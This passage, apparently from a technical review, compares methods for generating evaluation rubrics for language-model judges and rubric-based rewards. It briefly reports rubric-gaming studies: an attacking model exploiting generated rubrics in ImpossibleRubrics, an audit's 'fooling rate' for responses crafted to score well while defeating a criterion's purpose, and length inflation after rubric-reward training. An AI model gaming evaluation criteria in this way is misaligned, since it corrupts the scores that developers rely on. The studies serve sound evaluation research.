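The table has no column for people judging without a rubric. If they would have scored 85% on their own, the generated rubrics made their judgments worse. If they would have scored 60%, the generated rubrics didn't help, and the human-written rubrics helped them notice something they would have missed.

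### What the selected pairs can show

A judge can score below 50% on RubricBench and still do better than guessing on ordinary data. One that always chose the longer response would be wrong on every pair that the length rule selected, but it might do well elsewhere. Tkachenko and colleagues attribute the low RubricBench scores of all the methods they tested to the benchmark's deliberately difficult pairs. Without a rubric, for example, GPT-OSS-120B scored 55.2% on RubricBench in Sun and colleagues' tests but averaged 87.0% across the parts of RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench.

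The filter for reasoning errors may have lowered the scores more directly. Zhang and colleagues don't make clear whether the errors they looked for were in the responses or in the judges' evaluations. If the errors were in the evaluations, the team selected pairs that language models already judged badly.

The human rubrics came from the same project as the benchmark, which may have given them an advantage. The annotators who wrote them didn't see the responses, and the preference labels appear to come from the source datasets, so the annotators didn't simply write criteria to fit the labels. But they probably knew that the project was looking for unstated requirements and for substance over style, and the generators didn't have this information. Testing rubrics from outside experts, or from a generator given information about how the team selected the prompts, would show how much of the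 gap comes from this knowledge.

### Results with newer models

Sun and colleagues tested several newer judges alongside some of the original ones.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.1% | 51.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2% | 59.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 57.9% | 60.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 63.7% | 57.6% |
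| GPT-5.4 | 61.1% | 60.3% |

The average scores are 58.0% without a rubric and 58.2% with the judge's own rubric, so the improvement found in the original study largely disappears. GPT-4o-mini scores 16 points higher without a rubric than it did in that study, presumably because the instructions or scoring differed. The gap between generated and human rubrics holds up better. GPT-OSS-120B, the only judge that Sun and colleagues tested with the human rubrics, scored 83.1% with them, 24 points higher than with its own rubrics.

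All these judges are at least several months old, but two studies on other data used newer models to write rubrics. In *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), an attacking model tried to exploit rubrics from eleven generators. On the 45 hardest tasks, it succeeded against 98% of Claude Haiku 4.5's rubrics, 71% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 36% of Claude Opus 5's. Opus 5 was also the attacking model and helped decide which attacks had worked, so its exact figure is less certain. Newer models seem to write rubrics that are harder to exploit, but still far from safe.

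Skalnes and colleagues tested whether improving a response under a generated rubric also improves it under an expert's. They took GPT-5.6-Terra's responses to 105 HealthBench questions, had the model edit each one to meet every generated criterion, and calculated

transfer = net gain in expert criteria met / expert criteria that the original failed

If the original response fails four expert criteria and the edited one meets one more, the transfer is 0.25. Edits based on rubrics from Qwen3.8-27B did not improve responses under the expert rubrics, and edits based on rubrics from Opus 5 improved them slightly. However, edits that made a response fail the generated criteria substantially lowered its expert score. Generated rubrics may therefore be useful for detecting that a model has got worse, even if they are poor targets for improving it.

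Edits made to meet the expert criteria didn't reliably raise scores under the generated rubrics either. This shows that the two kinds of rubric require different improvements, but it doesn't prove that the expert rubrics are right.

### Closing the gap with preference data

Sun and colleagues' own method nearly matches the human rubrics without a person writing any criteria. A language model compares the two responses in each HelpSteer3 preference pair and collects criteria that distinguish them. The method then learns a weight for each criterion and trains a selector that picks six criteria for each new prompt. It repeatedly adds criteria for the pairs it still gets wrong, including new pairs whose worse response is designed to be plausible.

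With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, this method scored 82.8% on RubricBench, compared with 83.1% for the human rubrics. It depends on the learned weights, since accuracy fell to 64.3% when all six criteria counted equally. However, RubricBench also draws on HelpSteer3. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared long word sequences with their test sets, but the method could still have learned the preferences of the same annotators. A test on pairs from an unrelated source, chosen with the same filters, would be more convincing.

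The learned criteria and the human rubrics also make different mistakes. On about 13% of all pairs, only the learned criteria pick the right response, and on about another 13%, only the human rubrics do. Both are wrong on only 3.7%. The human rubrics failed on 194 pairs, and the learned criteria got 152 of these (78%) right. If most of those failures came from wrong or arbitrary labels, the learned criteria should have done little better than guessing on them.

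In one of the human rubrics' failures, the user asks for a short, polite email saying that they have no partners yet and will follow up later. The preferred response is one direct paragraph. The human rubric rewards completeness, so it picks a longer email that brings up topics the user didn't ask for.

### Where people preferred generated rubrics

*FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes rubrics for financial research questions. Experts write general guidance once, on matters such as acceptable evidence and how to allocate points. For each question, GPT-5.6 Sol searches for evidence and calculates the expected figures, using only sources from before a set date. Claude Opus 5 then reopens the sources and checks every value. Code enforces the rules for points and evidence, and a person steps in if the process fails. Each rubric has a time limit of an hour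 for writing and 50 minutes for review.

Three in-house analysts compared model-written rubrics with expert-written ones on 45 questions from three finance benchmarks. The analysts didn't know which was which and chose the one they would rather grade with.

| Benchmark | Preferred the generated rubric | Tie | Preferred the expert rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigFinanceBench | 32 | 4 | 9 |
| FrontierFinance | 42 | 1 | 2 |
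| Finance Agent Benchmark | 33 | 2 | 10 |
| All | 107 | 7 | 21 |

The analysts often complained that the expert rubrics required facts not requested in the question, especially on FrontierFinance. Three of the 45 expert rubrics also contained factual errors. One listed revenue as falling in two Intel divisions where it had grown.

The generated rubrics had faults too. One gave half its points for a new chief executive's name and start date, although most of the question was about the share price. One analyst preferred to reward a usable final result, while another wanted credit for each step.

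All three analysts preferred the generated rubrics to the expert ones by a wide margin, but they worked in-house, so an independent panel would be more persuasive. The review was also only partly blind. The generated rubrics used fractional points and the expert ones didn't, so an analyst who noticed this could tell the two kinds apart, though not which kind the experts had written.

Lee and colleagues also show that research makes generated rubrics more accurate. On BigFinanceBench, their rubrics matched 60.8% of the expert criteria, including the expected value, compared with 32.5% for direct prompting. Another method, Qworld, covered the topics of 91.8% of the expert criteria but gave the right value for only 24.1%, and its rankings of responses agreed least with the experts'. This supports the advice in *Chasing the Tail* to put the correct answer in the criterion.

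The other study, *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), concerns long answers to computer science questions. The researchers used Claude Opus 4 to go through a pool of research reports, collect the points a good answer should contain, and merge them into a rubric. Five experts each took five questions. For each question, they read and ranked three reports, then ranked three rubrics: the pooled one, one a model had written from its own knowledge, and one people had written for an earlier benchmark. The pooled rubrics won 70% of their comparisons, the other model-written rubrics 40%, and the human-written ones 28%.

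The experts ranked the rubrics by coverage of important content, comprehensiveness and usefulness for the task. Those standards favour a rubric assembled from many reports. The experts had also just read three reports on the question, which may have made a rubric with similar points look more complete.

### Why the results differ

| | RubricBench | Lee and colleagues | Hwang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
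| What the generator had besides the prompt | Usually nothing | Expert guidance, web search, code and a reviewer | A pool of research reports |
| What the criteria had to capture | Often an unstated intention | Correct figures as of a set date | The content of a thorough answer |
| How people or judges compared rubrics | Accuracy on preference pairs | Which rubric analysts would rather use | How experts ranked the rubrics |

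The studies used different measures, so their results don't contradict each other. Neither study that favours generated rubrics tested whether those rubrics pick the preferred response more often than human-written ones do.

Hwang and colleagues have evidence that a rubric can match experts' ratings of coverage better than their overall preferences. On questions in or near the experts' own fields, they compared reports by how many of the pooled rubric's points each one covered. The results agreed with the experts' ratings of coverage in 58.3% of 60 comparisons, but with their overall preferences in only 25.0%. Ties counted as a third possible outcome, so guessing would agree about a third of the time.

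The generators' inputs matter as much as the measure. In finance and computer science, the generators could look up facts, such as a revenue figure, that a human author might forget, get wrong or lack time to find. RubricBench's prompts more often depend on what the user would want but didn't say, which a search can't settle. For example, a user who forgot to give an interest rate might prefer either an estimate or a question.

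## Comparing prompt-specific rubrics across benchmarks

Nobody has yet tested all the methods for writing prompt-specific rubrics under the same conditions. The two broadest comparisons share only two rival methods, RRD and OpenRubrics, and one measures preference accuracy while the other measures correlation with expert rubrics.

### Nine methods on nine sets of pairs

Yang and colleagues ran the first comparison, which covered nine methods, including their own, Rubrics on Trial. They used four parts of JudgeBench, four parts of RM-Bench and the hard chat section of RewardBench. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the rubrics for all the prompted methods, and GPT-4.1-mini then checked every criterion. All criteria counted equally, and a tie earned half credit. In the table below, the JudgeBench and RM-Bench columns each average the benchmark's four parts, and the last column averages all nine sets.

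| Method | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | Hard chat | All nine sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 68.1% | 73.5% | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| TICK | 68.0% | 75.0% | 72.8% | 71.6% |
| RocketEval | 71.5% | 75.3% | 71.9% | 73.3% |
| RRD | 73.5% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 71.5% |
| Chasing the Tail | 77.0% | 76.0% | 72.0% | 76.0% |
| Rubric-RM, from OpenRubrics (trained) | 63.3% | 69.6% | 71.6% | 67.0% |
| Rubric-ARM (trained) | 63.2% | 69.7% | 78.0% | 67.7% |
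| Rubric-ARROW (trained) | 61.3% | 66.1% | 76.0% | 65.1% |
| Rubrics on Trial | 79.4% | 79.6% | 77.0% | 79.2% |

Rubric-ARROW is a relative of Rubric-ARM that scores one response at a time instead of comparing two.

Rubrics on Trial scores highest on seven of the nine sets. Chasing the Tail beats it on JudgeBench coding, 69.9% to 68.5%, and Rubric-ARM beats it by one point on hard chat. Both gaps are too small to mean much. The coding scores are consistent with a set of 73 pairs, in which case Chasing the Tail's lead would be a single pair. The hard chat gap, on roughly 450 pairs, is well within the margin of error.

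RRD scores 5.4 points higher than direct prompting on JudgeBench, but nearly 3 points lower on RM-Bench and 6.5 lower on hard chat. Its largest drop, from 86.1% to 76.4%, is on RM-Bench's safety pairs. This is consistent with the original RRD paper's warning that the method's misalignment filter can fail when the right response is a refusal. RRD was also at a disadvantage because its sample responses came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4.1-mini, so it probably had none from a model stronger than the generator. In the original paper's tests, RRD scored 11 points lower without such responses.

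The trained generators all do better than direct prompting on RM-Bench's chat and code pairs, and two of them also do better on hard chat. They do much worse wherever a criterion needs to contain the right answer. On RM-Bench mathematics, direct prompting scores 79.6% and the trained generators score 64% to 67%. A small model often can't solve the problem it is writing a rubric for, and OpenRubrics also trains its generator on rubrics that leave out specific facts.

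That comparison also sets small models against a much larger one, so it doesn't show that training generators is a bad idea. The choice of generator matters a great deal even without training. On JudgeBench, direct prompting with GLM-5.1 reached 78.7%, about the same as the full Rubrics on Trial method with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1, the full method did worse than direct prompting with any of the other four generators.

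Rubrics on Trial outperformed direct prompting with all five generators on all three benchmarks. It also did so with each of the five verifiers that Yang and colleagues tried. So the advantage looks real, but its size depends on the models.

### Rankings against expert rubrics

Tkachenko and colleagues measured the rank correlation between each method's scores and those from expert rubrics. Their comparison includes two versions of QSRG, the generator trained on experts' preferences between research reports. One version gets only the prompt, and the other also gets sample responses and any reference material. The "selected draft" row shows results for Rubricon's starting rubric, before any refinement.

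| Method | ProfBench | ACE | PRBench | HealthBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRubrics | 0.202 | 0.276 | 0.071 | 0.119 | 0.167 |
| QSRG, prompt alone | 0.361 | 0.225 | 0.226 | 0.172 | 0.246 |
| QSRG, extra material | 0.267 | 0.301 | 0.353 | 0.279 | 0.300 |
| Codex agent | 0.283 | 0.333 | 0.363 | 0.294 | 0.318 |
| Selected draft | 0.345 | 0.352 | 0.421 | 0.339 | 0.364 |
| RRD | 0.394 | 0.316 | 0.497 | 0.365 | 0.393 |
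| Rubricon | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.516 | 0.388 | 0.428 |
| Typical standard error | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | |

Rubricon scores highest on all four benchmarks, but ProfBench is too small to distinguish it from RRD, or even from QSRG given only the prompt. On PRBench and HealthBench, where the estimates are much more certain, Rubricon leads RRD by about 0.02.

RRD is the strongest competing method here, although it barely beat direct prompting in the first comparison. The two results differ less than they seem to, because the selected draft is close to direct prompting, apart from the extra material its generator received, and RRD beats the draft by only 0.029 on average. RRD does worse than the draft on ACE's everyday consumer questions and much better on PRBench's legal and financial ones. In the first comparison, it likewise gained on JudgeBench's technical questions and lost on chat. Splitting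 criteria into narrower ones probably helps on prompts that need a lot of specific content and hurts when a simple answer would do.

OpenRubrics has the lowest average, and its correlation ranges from 0.071 on PRBench to 0.276 on ACE. This is partly because its generator received only the prompt, while Rubricon, RRD and the Codex agent also received sample responses, an expert's step-by-step reasoning for each PRBench task and an expert-written response for each HealthBench conversation. When the same QSRG generator received the extra material, its correlation on PRBench rose from 0.226 to 0.353.

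Access can't be the whole explanation, because QSRG did much better than OpenRubrics on PRBench with the prompt alone. OpenRubrics uses a smaller generator and writes about 9 criteria for a PRBench task, compared with QSRG's 20. The verifier may have hurt it too. Tkachenko and colleagues gave their verifier the response and one criterion but not the prompt, which Yang and colleagues did include. Rubricon's instructions require criteria that make sense on their own, but OpenRubrics has no such rule, and a verifier can't judge whether a response "addresses the question" without the prompt.

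### OpenRubrics in its own tests and in others'

Liu, Xu and colleagues report much better results for OpenRubrics. Their Rubric-RM-8B, used with its own trained judge, averaged 70.1% over ten test sets, and 73.0% with voting over five judge runs. The best competing model of similar size averaged 61.7%. Qwen3-8B, without further training, averaged 57.7% when it wrote a rubric and then judged with it. They attribute Rubric-RM-8B's 12.4-point advantage over Qwen3-8B to their training data.

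*Beyond Rubrics* repeats four of these ten tests with a later release of the models and somewhat fewer prompts.

| Test set | Untrained, in OpenRubrics | Rubric-RM-8B, in OpenRubrics | Untrained, in *Beyond Rubrics* | Rubric-RM-8B, in *Beyond Rubrics* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench chat | 74.2% | 88.2% | 90.7% | 92.3% |
| RewardBench hard chat | 64.2% | 74.1% | 69.0% | 74.2% |
| RewardBench 2 focus | 44.0% | 82.2% | 74.0% | 85.0% |
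| RewardBench 2 precise instructions | 8.1% | 34.4% | 34.7% | 43.9% |

Rubric-RM did at least as well in the outside test as in its own. The untrained model did far better in the outside test than in Rubric-RM's own, so the average gain from training was only 6.7 points in the outside test, compared with 22.1 in Rubric-RM's own.

Different scoring probably explains part of this. Guessing among RewardBench 2's four responses should score 25%, so 8.1% is hard to explain unless the scoring was stricter. Liu, Xu and colleagues may have required the correct response to win three separate comparisons. But the gain also falls on the RewardBench sets, which have only two responses per prompt, from 14.0 points to 1.6 on chat and from 9.9 to 5.2 on hard chat. The training seems to help, but by much less than the original figures suggest.

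The choice of test sets also favors OpenRubrics. Half of the ten measure instruction-following, which suits a method that turns every explicit instruction into a hard rule, and none is devoted to safety, mathematics or code. When *Beyond Rubrics* included prompts in these areas, Rubric-RM-8B scored 37.2% on the safety portion of RewardBench 2. On RM-Bench as a whole, it scored 62.3%, while Qwen3-8B scored 71.9% without a rubric or further training.

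The CDRRM paper reports RM-Bench scores of 62.2% for Rubric-RM-8B and 86.1% for its own generator with an untrained judge of the same size. The CDRRM generator received both responses as input during training, so the 24-point gap reflects the information it was given as well as how it was trained.

Two evaluations of Rubric-RM on HealthBench gave very different results. Liu, Xu and colleagues report 68.3% for a version trained on science data, which pairs a specialised generator with its matching judge, against 51.8% for the untrained model. Tkachenko and colleagues used the general release with someone else's verifier and found a correlation of just 0.119.

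### Judges that do better without the rubric

Liu, Xu and colleagues don't report how their trained judge performs without a rubric. *Beyond Rubrics* reports this for Rubric-RM-4B, which scores 56.5% on RewardBench 2 without its rubrics and 51.3% with them. The table gives the same comparison for other judges. Each judge's rubrics were written from the prompt alone, either by its own generator or by the judge itself.

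| Judge | All five domains, without | With | Safety, without | With | Other four domains, without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM-4B | 56.5% | 51.3% | 52.5% | 34.3% | 57.5% | 55.6% |
| Rubric-RM-8B | 55.9% | 54.4% | 45.6% | 37.2% | 58.4% | 58.7% |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | 62.0% | 60.8% | 62.3% | 42.7% | 61.9% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 50.6% | 69.6% | 41.1% | 53.9% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 68.7% | 68.0% | 60.9% | 68.3% | 70.6% |
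| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.2% | 75.8% | 77.1% | 73.2% | 77.3% | 76.4% |

Five of the six judges do worse overall with rubrics, and safety accounts for most of the drop. As on RubricBench, a rubric written from a harmful request tends to reward responses that fulfil it. Outside safety, Rubric-ARM and DeepSeek-V4-Flash gain 2 to 3 points with rubrics.

The other domains also differ from one another. Rubrics lower the accuracy of all six judges on factual questions, by 4 to 7 points, but raise it for five of the six on precise instructions, by up to 12 points. The second result is less certain because only 60 prompts in that domain remained for testing. Both results are plausible, since the generator can copy explicit instructions from the prompt into the rubric but can't foresee which false statement a response will contain.

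A further test keeps Qwen3-8B as the judge and changes only who writes the rubric. It is the cleanest evidence on generator size.

| Source of the rubric | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 57.0% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-8B itself | 50.6% | 78.0% |
| Rubric-RM-8B | 51.3% | 75.1% |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | 51.6% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.0% | 82.7% |

Training an 8B rubric generator raises the judge's score by at most a point, and Rubric-RM's training lowers the score on RewardBench. Switching to a much stronger generator adds 5 to 6 points, which only brings the judge back to its score without a rubric.

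One weakness of these results is that the researchers used the same prompt template for every model, including the trained judges, which had learned to use their own templates. That could hurt Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM both with and without the rubric, and not necessarily by the same amount. It doesn't affect the general-purpose models in the same way, and one of them, Qwen3-8B, loses more than any of the trained judges.

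OpenRubrics reports one contrary result. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite averaged 64.9% on the ten test sets when it judged directly and 71.3% with rubrics from GPT-4.1-mini. About 70% of that gain comes from the two RewardBench 2 sets with the oddly low scores. On RewardBench chat, the rubrics lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 79.6%.

### Replacing the rubric with a guide for each domain

*Beyond Rubrics* argues that rubrics fall short because of their format as well as their content. A list of criteria applies to every response unconditionally and can't easily express a rule such as "check the facts first, and compare style only if neither response contains an error". Its alternative, Eval-Skill, writes one guide per domain and puts it in the judge's prompt. Each guide has an ordered workflow and a set of principles, each with a condition, a rule, an example and a mistake to avoid.

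Eval-Skill builds the guide from 100 labelled cases. The judge tries the cases, and a stronger model compares its attempts with the right answers and drafts advice for each small batch. The stronger model then writes five different workflows from these drafts. Eval-Skill tests all five on the 100 cases, keeps the best two and adds a third that merges them. It then extends each workflow with principles in the same way and picks the guide that scores best.

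Eval-Skill produces large gains on RewardBench 2, raising Qwen3-8B from 57.0% to 70.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 68.3% to 86.8%. But it learns from 100 labelled examples in the domain it is tested on, while the rubric generators get none. A benchmark's refusal policy is much easier to learn from 100 examples than to guess from one prompt, which is consistent with the rise in DeepSeek's safety score from 68.0% to 96.4%. A fair test would give a rubric generator the same 100 examples.

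The guides also transfer poorly to other kinds of prompts. A guide built on RewardBench 2's focus domain, which tests whether responses stay on topic, cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on factual questions by about a fifth. On pairs made from HealthBench, Qwen3-8B gained less than a point from its guide, and a single guide for all of JudgeBench didn't help the smaller judges. The approach seems best suited to a team that repeatedly judges one kind of prompt and already has some labels.

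### What each comparison holds constant

| | Yang and colleagues | Tkachenko and colleagues | Liu, Xu and colleagues | *Beyond Rubrics* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that writes the rubric | Same for all prompted methods, different for trained ones | Same for all prompted methods, different for trained ones | Same base model for Rubric-RM-8B and the untrained baseline | Varied with the judge held fixed |
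| Model that applies it | Same for all, sees the prompt | Same for all, doesn't see the prompt | Each system's own judge | Same judge with and without a rubric |
| Information besides the prompt | Only responses that the methods generate themselves | Samples and references for prompted methods and one version of QSRG | None | None for rubrics, 100 labelled cases for Eval-Skill |
| Ties | Half credit | Not relevant to the correlations | Judge has to choose | Judge has to choose |

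None of the four isolates every factor. Yang and colleagues' table is the best guide to choosing between prompted methods. The with-and-without tests in *Beyond Rubrics* are better for deciding whether to use a generated rubric at all.

Using the same verifier in the first two comparisons makes them fairer by preventing a strong judge from compensating for a weak rubric. But the shared verifier is also less fair to Rubric-RM, whose trained rubric generator is tested without its own judge. That judge learned to check the most objective rule first, an ability that equal weighting leaves unused.

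The rule for scoring ties matters most for short rubrics, such as those from OpenRubrics, so counting ties as errors would probably have placed OpenRubrics lower in Yang and colleagues' table.

All four papers also test a method of their own, and in each paper that method has a higher average than the systems it competes with directly. Authors know their own method best and have the most reason to tune it, so second place for a rival method is more persuasive than first place for their own. Yang and colleagues had no reason to favour Chasing the Tail, and Tkachenko and colleagues had no reason to favour RRD.

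### Does higher accuracy make a better reward?

Many teams want to use rubrics for training as well as testing. Frick and colleagues' results on RewardBench had already suggested that accuracy doesn't guarantee a good training signal.

Yang and colleagues checked this for rubrics by training three small models on about 2,000 prompts from real conversations. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained models' responses with GPT-4 Turbo's on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0. The last three columns give the win rates, adjusted for length.

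| Rubrics used as the reward | Accuracy on the nine sets | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 16.7 | 29.1 | 40.2 |
| Direct prompting | 71.1% | 18.8 | 31.9 | 42.2 |
| TICK | 71.6% | 18.1 | 29.6 | 42.8 |
| RocketEval | 73.3% | 18.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Chasing the Tail | 76.0% | 19.4 | 35.7 | 43.7 |
| Rubrics on Trial | 79.2% | 20.6 | 38.5 | 44.0 |

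The more accurate rubrics generally trained better models. Rubrics on Trial came first in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and measure that Yang and colleagues report on this and two other benchmarks. But the differences are often small. For Qwen3-4B, the best three methods are within 0.3 points of one another, and Yang and colleagues don't mention repeating the training runs to see how much the results vary. The experiment also left out RRD and the trained generators, so it doesn't show whether their lower accuracy would have made them worse rewards.

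Some of the apparent improvement comes from response length. Without adjusting for length, training on Rubrics on Trial raises Qwen2.5-7B's win rate by 19.3 points, about twice the adjusted gain of 9.5.

The same trained models also answered 1,000 difficult HealthBench questions. Qwen2.5-7B's completeness score rose from 13.9 to 19.3, but its accuracy score rose only from 22.4 to 22.9. Rubric rewards seem to have made its answers more complete but not much more accurate. That isn't surprising after training on general conversation, but it matters to anyone hoping to improve a medical model this way.

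Tkachenko and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 medical prompts from HealthBench, one with Rubricon's rubrics and the other with RRD's. They then scored both copies on 500 other HealthBench prompts using the physicians' criteria. The Rubricon copy scored 0.739 and the RRD copy 0.708, a difference of 0.0315 (95% confidence interval 0.0207 to 0.0427).

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite supplied the verdicts in both training and the final test, so the copies might have learned to write responses that it in particular scores highly. Two other verifiers scored the same responses much lower, with Claude Sonnet 5 giving the Rubricon copy 0.571, but the gap between the copies stayed between 0.027 and 0.035.

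The confidence interval accounts for the choice of test prompts but not for the randomness of a single training run. The model started at about 0.61, so training on RRD's rubrics produced three quarters of the gain from training on Rubricon's. Tkachenko and colleagues don't report results for a copy of the model trained on direct prompting or on the physicians' own rubrics, so it is unclear how much of the possible gain either method achieved.

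Liu, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on preference pairs labelled by Rubric-RM. They used DPO, which trains a model on chosen and rejected responses without computing rewards during training. The model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 77.3 to 79.5, whereas training on pairs labelled by Skywork, a scalar reward model, lowered it to 76.0. On general chat, the average scores were close, at 48.6 with Rubric-RM's labels and 47.9 with Skywork's. Rubric-RM's labels therefore helped most with precise instructions, which is also where rubrics help judges most.

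These experiments change the rubric, but Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, kept the rubrics fixed and changed how the judge reports its verdicts. They trained two small models on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak judge (Qwen2.5-3B) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-20B), and measured each judge's accuracy against the majority verdict of three larger models.

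Their clearest result is that, with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, replacing yes-or-no verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 produced better models after training in seven of eight comparisons, even though it made the verdicts less accurate in all four settings. With the weaker judge, ratings produced better models in only three of eight. The combined result of 10 out of 16 could easily be chance, since 10 or more would occur 23% of the time if both methods were equally good, but the result for the stronger judge is harder to attribute to chance.

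Tied scores are the likely reason. GRPO learns only from differences within a group, so if all eight responses to a prompt earn 0.8, the model learns nothing from them. Ratings reduced the share of tied responses in all eight settings. Yes-or-no criteria may still be the right choice for evaluation, where each verdict has to be correct, but a coarser score can be worse for training even if it is more accurate.

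Judges that gave the verdict before explaining it trained the best models in 12 of 16 settings. Zhang, Li and colleagues suspect that when a weak judge reasons first, its faulty reasoning can lead it to the wrong verdict. RubricEval, however, found that giving a rationale before the verdict improves accuracy, so both orders are worth testing on the judge being used.

Accuracy and usefulness fell together when the judge checked all the criteria in one call. Accuracy fell in seven of eight settings, ties became more common, and the trained models did better in only 6 of 16 comparisons.

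Rubric scores can also improve responses without any training. When a judge used them to pick the best of several responses, its pick outscored a single response in all 32 settings, by an average of 7.8 points when choosing from 4 responses and 17.2 when choosing from 40. But the final grader used the same kind of rubric as the judge, so this mainly shows that judges can apply a rubric consistently enough to find a response that satisfies it.

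Before a long training run, a team can check whether ties will be a problem just by sampling eight responses to each prompt, scoring them, and counting how often all eight get the same reward. If that happens often, finer scores may help more than a more accurate rubric.

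## Comparing reusable rubrics across datasets and quality measures

A flaw in a reusable rubric affects every prompt that a judge scores with it. To look for such flaws, Roy and colleagues tested the rubrics that PReMISE, Inverse Constitutional AI, AutoRule, CritiQ and Auto-Rubric had learned from their four preference datasets. They also tested AgentEval, which starts from a task description instead of preference pairs.

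*Assessing and Verifying Task Utility in LLM-Powered Applications* (Arabzadeh, Huo and colleagues, 2024) presents AgentEval, which is designed to help developers measure how well an application serves its users. One model writes criteria, each with a scale, and a second scores solutions on them. A third drops criteria whose scores vary too much between runs or don't fall when a quarter of a solution's sentences are removed.

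AgentEval's criteria for competition mathematics included clarity, efficiency and completeness, each scored from 0 to 2. Arabzadeh and colleagues call the scoring robust because its standard deviation across 50 runs was mostly no more than about half the mean. That standard is lenient, since a solution averaging 1 could score 0 or 2 in a quarter of the runs and still meet it. They tested AgentEval only on mathematics and simulated household tasks, where success is clearly defined, and had no human evaluation. The PReMISE audit uses AgentEval to judge chat responses, which goes well beyond those tests.

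### The four kinds of test

Three models score a rubric's structure by checking whether each criterion measures one thing, avoids contradicting itself, can be judged from the prompt and response alone, is concrete enough to apply and has a clear scope. The score is the average number of these requirements that a criterion meets. Because the models check one criterion at a time, they can't detect conflicts between criteria. PReMISE's rubric for HH-RLHF scores 4.00 out of 5, although one criterion calls for accepting the user's premise without challenging it and another calls for correcting false claims in the first sentence.

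For reliability, Roy and colleagues measure agreement between three judges (Krippendorff's alpha), the flip rate and paraphrase stability. The flip rate can look high even when a judge is fairly consistent, because the judge compares each pair five times and the pair counts as a flip if even one run differs from the majority. A judge that gave the minority verdict in 6% of runs would have a flip rate of about 27%.

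The most direct test of how well a rubric fits preferences is its preference accuracy on up to 3,000 new pairs per dataset. The judges are DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2.5 and the much smaller Qwen3-32B, and each verdict is the majority of five runs. With one prompt template, the judge reads the rubric and names a winner, while with the other it scores each criterion first.

A second test, the cross-validated fit, uses only the criteria. DeepSeek-V3 scores both responses on every criterion, and a logistic regression learns how to weight the differences between the scores. It then predicts the labels of pairs that it wasn't trained on.

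Roy and colleagues also check how many criteria apply to a typical prompt, whether they apply more often to the dataset they came from than to another, and how many distinct qualities they measure. For the last of these, they use the effective dimensionality:

D = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

Here p_i is the share of the variation in scores along the i-th independent direction. If two criteria vary equally and have a correlation of 0.8, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and the criteria count as 1.4 dimensions instead of 2. Random scores would also be nearly independent, so a high value isn't always good.

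The last test measures resistance to gaming. For each criterion, an attacking model writes 500 responses meant to score well while violating the criterion's purpose. The fooling rate is the share of these responses that DeepSeek-V3 scores at least 7 out of 10 and that another model, the verifier in this test, labels as exploits. In a check on 42 responses, people agreed with 16 of the verifier's 22 exploit labels and found three exploits it had missed. The fooling rates are therefore more useful for comparing rubrics than as exact figures.

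### No source leads on every measure

The table shows averages over the four datasets, except for the applicability figures, which come from UltraFeedback alone. "Reselected" is the PReMISE rubric after the optional step of dropping criteria that don't favour the preferred response.

| Source | Structure (out of 5) | Agreement (alpha) | Flip rate | Fooling rate | Criteria that apply to a typical prompt | Preference accuracy |
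|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.582 | 28.1% | 33.0% | 82% | 68.2% |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 3.44 | 0.558 | 37.8% | 51.7% | 63% | 67.5% |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.513 | 25.9% | 50.2% | 40% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.358 | 34.6% | 43.9% | 75% | 68.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.319 | 13.9% | 29.7% | 3% | 68.7% |
| PReMISE, discovered | 4.21 | 0.531 | 26.3% | 46.4% | 58% | 65.0% |
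| PReMISE, reselected | 3.83 | 0.499 | 24.1% | 43.2% | 34% | 68.6% |

Auto-Rubric has the highest accuracy, the fewest flips and the lowest fooling rate, but also the lowest agreement between judges, probably because its criteria rarely apply. Its criteria for UltraFeedback include converting pounds to ounces correctly and encoding a message with a particular cipher. On any other prompt, a judge can rate both responses equally every time, which produces few flips but leaves little real variation for judges to agree on. A bad response also has few chances to earn a high score.

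The audit may not have tested Auto-Rubric in its finished form. The 20 criteria in the audit seem to come from an earlier stage or version of the method. Xie and colleagues' finished rubric has five broad headings, such as factual accuracy and clear presentation, and each favours one response over the other in 72% to 98% of test cases.

AgentEval has the opposite problem because it produced the same four criteria for every dataset: helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and relevance. They apply to 82% of UltraFeedback prompts and 88% of prompts from another dataset. Judges probably agree on these criteria because they already use them without a rubric.

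Better-structured rubrics don't always make judges more accurate. AutoRule's rubrics have by far the worst structure because many of their criteria bundle several requirements. One criterion requires secure code with error handling, meaningful variable names, platform-specific optimisation and framework best practices. Yet judges were 3.2 points more accurate with AutoRule's rubrics than with PReMISE's well-formed discovered rubrics.

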